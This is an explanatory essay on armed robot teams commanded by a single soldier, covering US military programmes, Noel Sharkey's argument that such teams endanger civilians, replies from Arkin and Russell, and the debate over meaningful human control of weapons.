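# Armed Robot Teams Under a Single Human Commander: The Risk to Civilians and the Case for Human Control

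## How the idea of one soldier commanding many armed robots arose

An armed robot team is a group of armed ground or aerial robots that work on one task under one human commander. The US armed forces have planned for such teams since at least the mid-2000s. By 2008 one opponent, Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, was warning of dire consequences for civilians. Defenders answer that a person can keep control of the decision to kill while machines do most of the other work. The armed forces sometimes asked for much less than critics feared, but in one case they asked for just as much.

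### Teams, drones and swarms

The commander is the one soldier who gives a robot team its task and is responsible for what it does. An operator is anyone who steers or monitors a robot, whatever their rank. In a small unit, one soldier may well be both.

The best-known military robot is the remotely piloted drone, such as the Predator. Sharkey, in *Killing Made Easy*, describes crews at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada who sat at consoles thousands of miles from the war and decided when to fire. This arrangement keeps pilots out of danger but does not reduce the number needed, because every aircraft still needs people to fly it and watch its cameras. *One-Control Many*, from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, reported that most uncrewed systems in use needed crews of several people. It described a control system that would let one operator run three to six ground and aerial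 vehicles.

A swarm is a team of robots that coordinate among themselves, so the commander directs the group rather than each machine. If a soldier sends four robots to four street corners with an order for each, they are a team but not a swarm. They are a swarm if the soldier tells them only to watch the block, and they divide up the corners themselves and close the gap when one breaks down. When each robot needs its own orders, the soldier's attention limits the size of the team. A swarm loosens that limit, but the soldier may not know why a given machine is where it is.

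Armies most often say that they want one soldier to command many robots because it saves manpower. In 2007 the Pentagon paid $99,971 for a study called *Human and Unmanned Teams for Tracking Elusive Dismounts (HUNTED)*, a "dismount" being a soldier's word for a person on foot. The study assumed that each robot in combat tied up at least one operator, whom small units could not spare. Another reason is safety, since a robot can enter a building ahead of the soldier. A third is firepower: Sharkey calls robots "force multipliers", meaning that they let a few soldiers do the work of many, and describes one soldier as the "nexus" who sets off a large attack from the ground and the air. Sharkey is a critic describing the military's aim, but the plans of the time support his main point.

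### Future Combat Systems

The US Army invested heavily in the idea in the 2000s through its Future Combat Systems programme. RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* describes the programme as the largest and most ambitious acquisition the Army had ever planned. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, described the concept as replacing most of the Army's existing combat systems with a family of crewed and uncrewed vehicles on one information network.

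Government Executive's *System of Systems* lists 18 systems, including eight crewed vehicles, four ground robots and four drones. The ground robots ranged from a 30-pound machine to the Armed Robotic Vehicle, which weighed five to six tons. The drones ranged in size from a 15-pound aircraft that a soldier could carry to Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter that could fly for up to 24 hours. The list also includes a container of 15 precision missiles that could operate independently or under a soldier's remote control.

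*Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005), a National Academies summary of a workshop held that year, reports that participants expected operators would have to control aerial and ground robots together, sometimes as controllers and sometimes only as monitors or supervisors. Two years later, according to the Military.com article *T.M.I., Robo-Dude* (2007), Army engineers had mocked up the job by linking two consoles of three touch screens each. At one console, an engineer played a vehicle crewman in charge of four robots: a Fire Scout, and ground robots with cameras and guns. The crewman also had to watch the view outside his own vehicle. The engineers were already worried about overload and used the consoles partly to find out when it sets in.

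This laboratory simulation, in which one soldier had four robots and several guns, is one of the clearest examples of the idea from the period. The ground robots that the Army could actually arm were much cruder. In June 2007 it sent three SWORDS robots, which could carry machine guns, to Iraq, but as far as Sharkey could establish, nobody used them in action.

The Army cancelled Future Combat Systems in 2009, when it consisted of 14 systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army Future Combat System (FCS) "Spin-Outs" and Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV)* (2009). Keller, the editor of a defence-electronics magazine, described it as a $160 billion programme and reported that the Army had cut the crewed combat vehicles and restructured the rest around ground robots, drones, sensors and the network. Work on the robots therefore continued, at least for a time, after the end of the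 programme that was meant to link them to a new generation of armoured vehicles.

### The "pack of dogs" of 2008

The idea came to public notice through a request for a much smaller project. In 2008 the Army invited proposals for a "Multi-Robot Pursuit System" under a Pentagon scheme that pays small companies for early research. The blog post *Non-Cooperative Human Subjects* (2008) reprints the request in full. The Army wanted software and sensors that would let three to five robots, each under 100 kilograms, search a building with a human operator and find "a non-cooperative human subject".

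The technical problem came from the mathematics of pursuit and evasion. The software had to move the robots through the rooms in a way that maximized their chance of finding the person and minimized his chance of slipping past them, while accounting for lines of sight and the limits of radio and sensors. If the operator joined the search on foot, the software also had to minimize the operator's chance of meeting the person. The Army warned that the robots might fail at obstacles or at "difficult choices", told bidders that the system should call the operator when it needed help, and left the operator's exact role as a research question. It listed search and rescue and firefighting among the possible civilian uses, and it did not ask for a weapon.

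New Scientist magazine showed the request to two British critics. Steve Wright of Leeds Metropolitan University, who studies police and military technology, focused on the phrase about the non-cooperative human. He saw the request as an early step towards robots that would "hunt down humans like a pack of dogs", and he expected the robots to become autonomous and armed once the software worked. He also expected them to have sensors for human breath and heartbeat, and said the technology for both already existed. Sharkey, the other critic, called the request a clear step towards one of the main goals of Future Combat Systems.

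Within days, The Register's *US forces want man-hunting robot wolfpacks* mocked them both. Its writer noted that the request came under the small-business scheme, not Future Combat Systems, and judged it more a way to create jobs than a serious push for technology. He thought that ground robots of the day had no chance against a person inside a building. But he added that frightened soldiers clearing houses already shoot people they should not, and that an operator at a safe distance might make fewer such mistakes.

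The correction about the scheme is fair, but it does not quite refute Sharkey's claim that the request was a step towards the big programme's goals, since a small research contract can be such a step. Wright's forecast is harder to judge. Nothing in the request indicates that the robots would be armed, so Wright was extrapolating, but iRobot, a maker of military robots, was already working on both weapons for robots and cooperation between them. The New Scientist article, which *Non-Cooperative Human Subjects* quotes, pointed out that the company had agreed the year before to mount Taser stun weapons on its machines. Its work on cooperation was funded by a $729,247 Army award for *Collaborative Engagement with Unmanned Systems* (2008), on the ground that current wars required the "engagement" of small groups and even single combatants.

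Defense Daily's *aptima works on improving sodiers robot coordination* describes CHAMP, multi-robot pursuit software that the firm Aptima was developing for the Army with iRobot and others. When one robot found someone, it might alert the soldiers through their headsets and stand guard while the other robots took over its share of the search. Aptima's project manager said that soldiers wanted "one-to-many control rather than just one-to-one". CHAMP probably grew out of the 2008 request, since the name and task match it closely, although Defense Daily does not make the connection. Here too the robots search and report, and the article does not mention them shooting.

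### The Air Force plan of 2009 and the Army aim of 2018

The US Air Force's *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) outlined three generations of a medium-sized drone to follow the Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper. The first would take off, land and eventually fly to its station by itself. The second would have swarm technology, allowing several aircraft to cooperate in "lethal and non-lethal missions at the command of a single pilot". Planners expected an early benefit from automating basic flight, which would reduce the number of operators needed while drones were in transit by up to 40 per cent.

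Military writers describe combat as a repeated cycle in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. The planners thought that by 2047 machines would complete this cycle in micro- or nanoseconds. They expected people to be increasingly "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions, rather than "in the loop". Machines could then make combat decisions within legal and policy limits without necessarily needing human input.

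On the same page, the planners made this conditional on political and military leaders first settling the legal and ethical questions, including who answers for a machine's mistakes. They also wanted commanders to set the degree of autonomy for each type of mission, and people to keep the power to override the system at any moment. That power seems hard to reconcile with decisions made in nanoseconds, because a person can change the machine's instructions for the rest of a mission but can't catch a single decision at that speed. The Air Force replaced the plan with *RPA Vector* in February 2014, so the plan is evidence of what planners wanted in 2009 but of little after that.

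In June 2018 Don Sando, who directed the office at Fort Benning in Georgia that worked out what equipment the Army would need, gave a briefing that Cox (2018) reported in *Army*. He too wanted to "break the one-soldier, one-robot link", and to put dozens of robots, in the air and on the ground, under one soldier. He talked mostly about cities, where tunnels, buildings and short lines of sight "consume soldiers". He described using the robots to scout large areas and to repair a radio network that an enemy had disrupted, but did not mention weapons.

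The Army had shown that about three versions of a common controller could run both air and ground robots, and it hoped to choose one by late 2019. Sando said the Army was "least developed on" swarms of ground robots. He also wondered how to train a soldier to command dozens of robots, since the leader of a small unit has only a few subordinates. Teams have run field trials since these plans were made.

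### In, on and out of the loop

The Air Force planners' phrases are now commonly used to describe a person's role in an attack, but they need stricter definitions than the planners gave them. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person approves that attack. The Predator is the usual example, because someone in Nevada had to decide whether to fire its missile. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself unless a person stops it in time. A warship's defensive gun works this way in automatic mode, firing at incoming missiles while a sailor stands ready to stop it. With a human out of the loop, no person can approve or stop the individual attack. Sharkey gave New Scientist the example of a robot that soldiers send where radio does not work, and that decides for itself whom to kill.

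An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The term therefore covers both the ship's gun in automatic mode and Sharkey's robot.

In practice, people use these labels loosely. Sharkey classed all the armed drones of his day as "in the loop", but he also wrote that the operator sometimes had only a very short time to veto the use of force. By these definitions, a human with a veto is "on the loop". An Air Force officer who presented a later plan for small drones used "on the loop" to describe how the aircraft would be flown. He wanted one pilot to supervise a whole fleet, but a human would still decide on airstrikes, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

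### Four functions

It therefore helps to ask which jobs the software does in any robot team. Four jobs matter, and engineers can automate each one without automating the others.

Moving is the easiest job to hand over to a machine, and hardly anyone objects to it. Examples include drones that land themselves and robots that find their own way round a building. Detecting means finding something and classifying it, for instance as a person behind a door. The 2008 pursuit system was meant to do only these two jobs.

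Choosing a target means deciding which person or object to attack. Software can do part of this by proposing a particular person or object and leaving the decision to a human, which is called target nomination. Firing means releasing the weapon. A robot may fire by itself at a target that a soldier has chosen, or it may choose the target itself and wait for a soldier to pull the trigger. A newspaper might call either robot "semi-autonomous", although the two divide the work in opposite ways.

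One soldier commanding dozens of robots must leave their movement and most of the detection to software, since nobody can steer thirty machines or watch thirty cameras. The soldier could still, in principle, choose the targets and fire. The two sides disagree about whether, in practice, a person with so much to watch would approve whatever the software proposed. Some people inside Future Combat Systems agreed with the critics about what robots should not be allowed to do. Sharkey quotes Colonel Lee Fetterman, who managed training and doctrine for the programme and had been glad of a robot to search caves in Afghanistan. Fetterman said the one thing soldiers should never let robots do was "the decide function".

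### Three rules of war

The law of war binds the people who plan and order an attack, whatever weapon they use. Three of its rules come up often in arguments about robot teams. All three are in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties that protect the victims of war.

Distinction means that soldiers may aim attacks only at combatants and military objects. If a robot's camera shows a man firing a rifle from a roof and a woman hanging out washing on the next one, only the man is a lawful target. Civilians lose their protection while they take part in the fighting. If soldiers doubt whether a person is a civilian, the Protocol requires them to treat that person as one. Such doubt is common. Sharkey mentions children forced to carry empty rifles, and insurgents burying their dead.

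Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Destroying a block of flats with thirty families inside to kill one sniper would break the rule, but firing at the same sniper when he is alone in a water tower would not. The test is what the attacker expected when he decided to attack, so the actual outcome does not by itself prove or excuse a breach.

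An attacker must take precautions to protect civilians before and during an attack. These include verifying the target, choosing means and timing that reduce the harm, and calling off an attack that proves unlawful. Suppose a robot team reports six fighters in a house and the commander orders a strike. A minute later, one of the cameras picks up children at a window. The commander must now reassess the attack and stop it if the harm to the children would be excessive. If he is looking at another robot's picture at that moment, he still has this duty but may not know that the children are there.

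## Sharkey's argument that such teams endanger civilians

Noel Sharkey was a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics when he took up the subject, and many British viewers knew him as a judge on the television series *Robot Wars*. He objects to machines that choose whom to kill, and he thought that putting one soldier in charge of many robots would lead to them. He was not against all military robots, and he credits those that deal with roadside bombs with saving many soldiers' lives.

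In September 2009 Sharkey, Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Rob Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts that campaigns for limits on military robots. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) called for international talks and proposed discussing a ban on armed autonomous systems, because "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". It also proposed limits on the range and weapons of robots under human control.

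At a workshop in Berlin in October 2010, a majority of participants went further and voted to call for a treaty that would also restrict how many remotely operated armed vehicles of each class a state could have and how long these could stay in action. Such a treaty could limit armed robot teams even if a person approved every shot. The participants accepted that there might be exceptions, for instance where weapons had long used automation or where people needed automation to survive an immediate threat.

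ICRAC rewrote its mission statement in July 2014 because governments had begun talks. Speaking for ICRAC at the UN in August 2018, Sharkey welcomed a general consensus that people must keep control of weapons, particularly their critical functions, chiefly selecting and attacking targets. Asaro now chairs ICRAC, and Sharkey is its emeritus chair.

### The argument in six steps

The list below puts together the steps of Sharkey's argument, which he did not list himself. They recur in his *Killing Made Easy* and in three other texts: *The grim reality of robots at war* (2008), *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009) and *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012).

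1. Armies want one soldier on the battlefield to be able to start a large robot attack from the air and the ground.
2. One soldier cannot remotely operate several robots alone.
3. The robots must therefore decide for themselves, including about whom to kill.
4. Robots cannot tell civilians from combatants.
5. Robots cannot judge whether an attack is proportionate.
6. Robots can roam as far as their fuel or batteries allow, so nobody can check in advance the whole area in which they might make these mistakes.

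Sharkey concludes that such weapons would kill civilians. In 2009 he wanted states to restrict or ban their use until international discussions had established how the weapons might pass an "innocents discrimination test". By 2012 he wanted a total ban on developing them. He also argued that nobody can punish a robot and that it would be hard to say who should answer for its mistakes.

### From too many robots to robots that choose

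Sharkey was right about what armies wanted, but some of his evidence is weaker than it looks. To show that killing without human intervention was high on the military agenda, he quotes the US National Research Council, which in 2005 advised the Navy and Marine Corps to "aggressively exploit" the benefits of autonomous vehicles. The quoted sentence is about gaining experience with existing vehicles to develop better ones, and it does not mention choosing targets.

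Some official statements supported keeping people in control of targeting. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*, a May 2013 paper that restates much of Sharkey's case, quotes a Pentagon plan under which people would keep the choice of individual targets "for the foreseeable future". The paper gives this little weight because the Pentagon's plans praise autonomy throughout. The promise is indeed weak, since it covers only the foreseeable future. Still, the Pentagon evidently believed that it could make robots more autonomous without letting them choose individual targets.

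Sharkey treats it as obvious that one soldier cannot operate several robots and gives no measurements. He is surely right if operating a robot means steering it. He adds that steering would take the soldier away from other duties. How many self-steering robots one soldier can supervise is a separate question, and the answer depends on how much else the robots do without help.

Sharkey's argument is weakest where it moves from "one soldier cannot steer them all" to "the robots must choose whom to kill", because an army can automate movement and leave targeting to people. Sharkey himself accepted that some movement could be automated. In an interview of about 2008 for Scientific American's *Robotics Prof Sees Threat in Military Robots*, he called it "quite realistic" for vehicles to carry supplies from place to place with nobody monitoring them. A driverless Chevrolet Tahoe had recently won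 a Pentagon contest by covering 60 miles of an urban course in four hours. An army could use the same ability to send twelve armed robots to twelve street corners and still require a soldier's permission before each one fires. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), the literature now generally accepts that autonomy is a matter of degree.

Commenting on the Air Force's plan to put several aircraft under one pilot, Sharkey writes that a human could not react in time to control them all at once, so the swarm would have to make the decisions.

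How many robots one soldier can supervise depends on how often they need a decision. If each robot reported a possible target every twenty minutes and the soldier needed two minutes to study the picture and decide, ten robots would take up all of his time. With thirty, he would miss two out of three reports. Even with five, he would fall behind if they all reported at once, which is likely when shooting starts. These figures are invented, but any real ones would also give a team size above which he could not review every report. At that point the army could use fewer robots, add soldiers, make the robots wait, or let them fire without approval. Sharkey's conclusion follows only if the army chooses the last option.

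Waiting is also less dangerous in some fights than in others. A ship's crew has seconds to stop a missile, but a robot that has found a man in a cellar can often wait, at the risk of losing the robot or letting a suspect escape. Sharkey worries most about wars against insurgents who live among civilians, and in many of those encounters a delay of a few minutes would be acceptable.

The pressure to drop human approval would be greatest if both sides had fast machines. Sharkey warned in an article for the United Nations Association in Britain that when machines with unknown programs meet, nobody can predict the outcome, which might include harm to civilians. ICRAC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2025) calls the military argument for speed circular and says that it feeds an arms race in automation. Armies under this pressure might plausibly choose to give up human approval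 one after another. Sharkey's original wording made it sound as if they would have no choice, but his later work on levels of human control assumes that they do have one.

### Why recognition is hard

Sharkey argued that robots cannot recognise civilians, partly because of the limits of their sensors. Cameras, infrared detectors, sonar, lasers and similar devices may show that something is human but not much more. He knew of laboratory systems that recognised still faces, but doubted that they would work on moving people in a battle. He noted that British teenagers defeat surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets.

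The next problem is the lack of a precise definition of a civilian. A programmer could instruct a robot "if civilian, do not shoot", but this would work only if the programmer could also specify what a civilian is. The law does not help much. Sharkey says that the 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and that the 1977 Protocol essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant.

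A robot with perfect cameras and a usable definition would still have to judge people's intentions. Sharkey's children with empty rifles look armed but threaten nobody. His example of insurgents burying their dead is less clear, because they may still be legitimate targets in law at the graveside. It shows that a decent soldier might hold his fire when the rules would let him shoot, which is a separate issue from telling civilians and combatants apart. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives a clearer example, in which a soldier has to understand what a person intends to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter.

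Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) describes the basic method of weapons already in use, in which sensors collect data and software compares them with target profiles that someone encoded beforehand. The Israeli Harpy is a flying munition that detects radar signals, checks them against a database of friendly ones and dives on the radar if it finds no match. Sharkey points out that it cannot tell whether the radar is at an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school.

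A US Navy engineer, J. S. Canning, hoped to avoid the problem by letting machines target only other machines, with humans responsible for targeting people. Sharkey replied that a robot usually cannot hit a weapon without hitting whoever is holding it, and that it may fail to recognize a weapon in the first place. He imagined a robot shooting a little girl who points her ice cream at it to offer it some.

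Sharkey conceded that if all enemy fighters wore clearly marked uniforms, or better still radio tags, the problems might not differ much from those of ordinary bombardment. So his claim is mainly about wars in which fighters dress like civilians.

### Weighing civilian lives

Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem, choosing and aiming a weapon so that an attack does the least harm, and a hard one, deciding whether to attack at all. The US military already had software for the easy problem, known as "bugsplat". In his example of an attack near a school with 200 children, the bomb that the software recommends might kill fifty of them, while another bomb would kill them all.

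That decision requires some idea of how likely it is that the target is there. If a tip passes through three people who are each 90 per cent reliable, and their errors are independent, it has about a 73 per cent chance of arriving intact. Software can calculate this if somebody knows the reliabilities, but often nobody does. In the American assassination programme during the Vietnam War, South Vietnamese officials put names on the list to wipe out gambling debts or settle family quarrels. Even with a good estimate of the probability, there is no number for the value of killing one insurgent, or for how many dead children would be too many.

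Commanders have no such numbers either. Sharkey admits that they make these decisions almost daily and that their measure is subjective. The lack of a formula therefore does not by itself show that a machine would do worse than a person. He also claims that the decision needs someone who can draw on experience, understand the situation and answer for the result. This is a good reason to keep a human in the loop, but it does not count against a robot team whose commander decides on each attack and has the time and information to do so.

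### The submunition with a fixed footprint

Sharkey's best comparison is with the BLU-108, a small weapon that a larger bomb scatters over an area. It comes down by parachute until an altitude sensor fires a rocket, which spins the weapon back upwards. It then throws out four warheads at right angles to one another. Each warhead has an infrared sensor that detects hot objects such as vehicles, and a laser that measures their profile. If the warhead finds a match, it attacks.

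The BLU-108 is thus an autonomous weapon, and Sharkey thinks engineers of the 1940s would have called it a robot. It can tell a hot object of a certain height from a cold one, but it can't tell an army truck from a bus. If a pilot dropped it on a town, it would destroy buses and cars. In Sharkey's view, it is legal only because people judge accurately where to drop it. He expected robots to be no better than this for the next 25 years.

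Those people can make that judgement because the weapon reaches only 820 feet (about 250 metres) in every direction. A commander can look at the whole area, roughly a fifth of a square kilometre, before he attacks. A robot that could travel ten kilometres in any direction might attack anywhere in an area 1,600 times as large. Sharkey adds that such a robot could also move out of radio contact.

Designers and commanders can, however, restrict a robot's range. Sharkey conceded in 2009 that if an army kept its robots inside a "kill box", a marked area where it allows attacks, the law could treat their use like a bombing mission. The Berlin workshop's limits on range and endurance follow the same thinking.

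Confining the robots to a box still leaves the problem of time, to which Sharkey gives less attention. The BLU-108 attacks soon after release, while the commander's information about the area is still current, but a robot might patrol the same box for hours. If the commander checks the streets at noon and finds them empty, a family may have come back for its belongings by four. The longer the robots stay, the less the commander's original decision covers what they do, and a larger team makes it harder for him to keep checking the area.

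### Arkin's case for cautious machines

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech whose research the US Army has funded, gives the most developed reply on recognition. He compares robots with real soldiers, many of whom break the rules. He was motivated partly by a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General on the attitudes and conduct of American troops in Iraq, which Sharkey also found worrying.

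Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, gives several reasons why machines might eventually do better than soldiers. A robot need not protect itself. A soldier who can't tell whether someone in a doorway is armed may shoot first, because a mistake could get him killed, but an army can send a robot closer and accept its loss. Robots may also get better sensors than human eyes, including radar that sees through walls, and they can combine reports from many sources faster than a person can. They feel no fear or anger. People under stress tend to fit new information to what they already believe, which Arkin says may explain why the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He also hopes that robots could record crimes by soldiers on their own side, and that soldiers would behave better if they knew this.

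Arkin's own design is a software check on the robot's weapon. It encodes the laws of war and the rules of engagement as prohibitions and obligations, and permits only attacks that satisfy them. Another part of the system tracks a number that Arkin calls guilt, which rises with each violation identified through human input. Once guilt passes a set maximum, the set of permitted lethal actions becomes empty and the robot stops firing (if V<sub>guilt</sub> > Max<sub>guilt</sub>, then P<sub>l-ethical</sub> = ∅).

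Sharkey first objects to Arkin's vocabulary. He describes a care-home owner who turns down the heating to save money, until the law forces him to fit a thermostat that keeps the residents warm. Nobody would call the thermostat ethical, and Sharkey argues that what Arkin calls "guilt" in a robot is the same kind of device, more accurately named a "weapons disabler". He fears that words like "guilt" and "compassion" will persuade politicians that the machines have moral judgement.

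Sharkey is right about the words, but his example partly supports Arkin, because the thermostat does keep the residents warm. If a robot killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, civilians would benefit whatever anyone called its software. Sharkey largely concedes this in *Killing Made Easy*, where he says the real value of Arkin's work would be to add safety constraints to armed robots.

His other, more serious objection is that Arkin's software depends on other systems to identify what is in front of the robot, and nobody had built those systems. By itself, the software could not distinguish between "a granny in a wheelchair and a tank". In one press account of the idea, a drone waits to destroy a car of terrorists until the car has overtaken a bus full of schoolchildren. Sharkey asks how the drone would know that the bus was not full of guards. He would rather spend the money on training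 and monitoring soldiers.

Arkin concedes most of this. He calls his work "baby-steps" and says he had tested the prototype only in simulation. He expects robots to outperform soldiers "not soon and not easily", and at first only in narrow situations in wars between states, not against insurgents. His list of unsolved problems includes target discrimination and recognising people who are out of the fight. He also supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards, though he thinks an outright ban is premature and probably unenforceable. He and Sharkey therefore agreed about the robots of their day but disagreed about whether research could solve the problem and whether states should forbid the attempt.

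Sharkey and Arkin both thought that war was becoming too fast for people. Sharkey saw this as a reason to stop building armed robots, whereas Arkin wanted to build better ones.

Arkin's point about self-preservation is his best one, but it applies equally to a robot that a soldier controls from a distance. That soldier is also safe and can wait, and better sensors would help him too. To make a case for autonomous weapons in particular, Arkin needs evidence that people still make bad decisions when they are in no danger. Sharkey supplies an example. In Afghanistan, the CIA operators of a Predator mistook a man for Osama bin Laden and killed three people, who according to later reports were local men collecting scrap metal. This case shows that remote crews make terrible mistakes, but it can't show that software would make fewer.

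### Recognition since then

Sharkey's claims about sensors are out of date, because machine vision has improved much faster than he expected. Scientific American reported, as an example of the limits of the time, that computers could not pick a cow out of a barnyard scene, which software on an ordinary phone can now do. In 2012 Sharkey thought that machines might achieve some limited discrimination within fifty years, in tightly constrained circumstances. He suspected that discrimination as good as a human's might be beyond computation, although he added in a footnote that an unforeseen event could change his mind.

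The missing definition is also less of an obstacle than Sharkey supposed, because programmers can now train software on many labelled examples instead of writing a definition. But people still have to label the examples. ICRAC complains that the training data for targeting software sort people into vague categories such as "operatives" or "affiliates" of an armed group, and that the boundary of the group itself is often unclear. If so, the lack of a clear definition still affects the software through its training data, where a soldier looking at the finished system is less likely to notice the problem.

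Lawyers do not always agree on what separates direct from indirect participation in the fighting. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that these categories become less reliable when the same conduct could count as either. The paper is about civilians who use autonomous systems in cyber operations, so it is only indirect evidence about armed robots. Still, nobody can label an example correctly if experts cannot agree on how to classify it.

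There is much less recent evidence on how often the machines are wrong, and there are few published figures on how often current systems mistake civilians for fighters. ICRAC, which is campaigning for a ban, doubts that predictions from past data hold up in a changing conflict, but it gives no error rates. Neither the progress of machine vision nor Sharkey's old examples settle whether a robot can read intentions.

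Software that scores well on tests could still flag far more civilians than fighters. Suppose that it correctly classifies 95 per cent of civilians and 95 per cent of fighters, and that it scans a district with 990 civilians and 10 fighters. It would flag nine or ten fighters and about fifty civilians, so roughly five out of six people on its list would be civilians. A soldier with the same accuracy would do no better, but a robot team could judge a thousand strangers in an afternoon, which one soldier does not normally do. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that the risk to civilians is immediate and potentially lethal when the weapon is a gun or a bomb, and singles out cities as a place where this matters for regulation.

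Arkin's cautious robot is a partial answer. Its designers could make it hold fire unless it was nearly certain that its target was a fighter, but it would then let many fighters go. An army probably would not accept this in the middle of a war, but a test could at least measure the trade-off.

### Russell's argument from scale

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction even if they make no mistakes, "because you can launch as many as you want". Someone who wants to use 10,000 armed drones must find 10,000 operators if each drone needs its own, but a handful of people can launch them all if the drones need no individual supervision.

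In November 2017 he and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film set in the near future. Palm-sized drones with face recognition and small explosive charges hunt down members of Congress and student activists, and a salesman claims that $25 million worth of them could kill half a city. The small charge was realistic enough. In April 2018 a Swiss government centre tested three grams of explosive on a model head and concluded that a victim would be very unlikely to survive. When the film came out, real drones could not coordinate as well as the ones it showed.

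Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, replied that defenders can jam, net or shoot down small drones, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He also doubted that a treaty would keep terrorists from building crude versions. Russell and three co-authors answered in January 2018 that many experts still found weapons of this kind plausible, and that history did not support Scharre's pessimism about bans. Scharre's point about defences is sound for a military base, which can prepare for an attack, but it applies less to people in a street, who have no jammers and no reason to expect an attack.

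Scharre also remarked that the weapons in the film are fairly discriminate, which points to a difference between Russell's argument and Sharkey's. Sharkey fears a robot that cannot tell a fighter from a child, whereas the drones in Russell's film find exactly the people they were sent to find, who are civilians. Better recognition would therefore weaken Sharkey's argument but increase the danger Russell describes. Requiring a person to approve each attack would help with both problems, because killing many people would again require many people. Armies would then save less manpower than they had hoped.

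## The reply that human control can be kept

A rule that a person must approve each attack can fail to give that person control, because a commander who presses a button whenever a screen prompts him to has approved every attack without deciding on any of them. People who think humans can stay in control of robot teams have therefore had to explain what a person must know and be able to do. Most of them call this standard "meaningful human control", but they disagree about how strict it should be.

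### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, promised the House of Lords that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". Two years earlier, the Ministry of Defence had published a doctrine note that was hard to reconcile with this promise. It described an uncrewed aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, who may then authorize an attack. According to the note, letting the aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal if somebody could show that the system assessed the rules of war properly.

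Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared the two texts a month after the minister spoke. Article 36 is a British campaign group named after the article of the 1977 Protocol that requires states to review new weapons. The paper pointed out that a person always sets some limits to a robot's mission, so the minister's promise could be true even of a robot that chose its own targets. It asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and to explain what that meant. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits the group with coining the phrase.

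The paper lists three requirements. The operator and the planners must have information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the effects of the weapon, and why each person or object was proposed as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

All this applies to each attack. One attack may include several targets, but Article 36 says control stops being meaningful if the weapon carries out several attacks that each require fresh thought about the target, the surroundings and the effects.

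Article 36 also wanted a person there for a legal reason. Proportionality has no formula, so a commander who applies it makes a moral judgement. The group argues that the law gets its force from people who could break it and choose not to. This argument would not persuade someone who cares only about how many civilians die, but it explains why better software would not satisfy every campaigner.

Article 36 (2016) describes the phrase as an approach to structuring discussion. Its vagueness, which probably helped it to spread, also caused confusion. In *The Question of Swarms Control* (2019), Maaike Verbruggen, a researcher in Brussels who studies military innovation, found that some writers used the phrase for a person's place in, on or out of the loop, and others for the stages of an attack at which people can intervene. Still others meant a legal means of keeping people responsible, or a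 principle of design.

### What the main accounts require

In a 2015 primer published by the Center for a New American Security, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre based their definition of human control on how ordinary weapons are used. Soldiers already fire missiles that steer themselves after launch, and shells at places they cannot see. A definition that excluded most of these weapons would set a standard that armies have rarely met. Under Horowitz and Scharre's definition, people must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, and must know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful. Designers must also test the weapon, and armies must train its operators, so that the operators can control it effectively.

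Heather Roff of Arizona State University and Richard Moyes of Article 36 wrote *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) for diplomats meeting in Geneva that April. They start from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts them to, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense.

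Article 36's summary of Roff and Moyes's paper lists four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human action, with the possibility of timely intervention; and accountability. The possibility of intervention is an addition to the group's 2013 list, which did not include a requirement that a person be able to stop an attack after starting it. Roff and Moyes also look for control before and after a weapon is used, which includes testing and later investigation.

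The United States dislikes the phrase, but one of its delegations told other states that an operator who reflexively approves a machine's recommendations exercises "little, if any, judgment" (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*). Unlike Article 36, the delegation concluded that people could also exercise judgement through automation. Firlej and Taeihagh call control direct when the system depends on a person, who may for instance be able to override it, and indirect when people have good reason to trust how the system will perform. Article 36's positive action is a form of direct control, while the testing that Horowitz and Scharre require is indirect.

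The most detailed theory of human control comes from two philosophers at Delft, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018). Their paper, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, begins with a theory of free will, on which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia may see an excellent reason to go out and help a person in the street and still be unable to go, so the process that keeps them inside does not respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a robot as part of the process through which a person acts, and they derive two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

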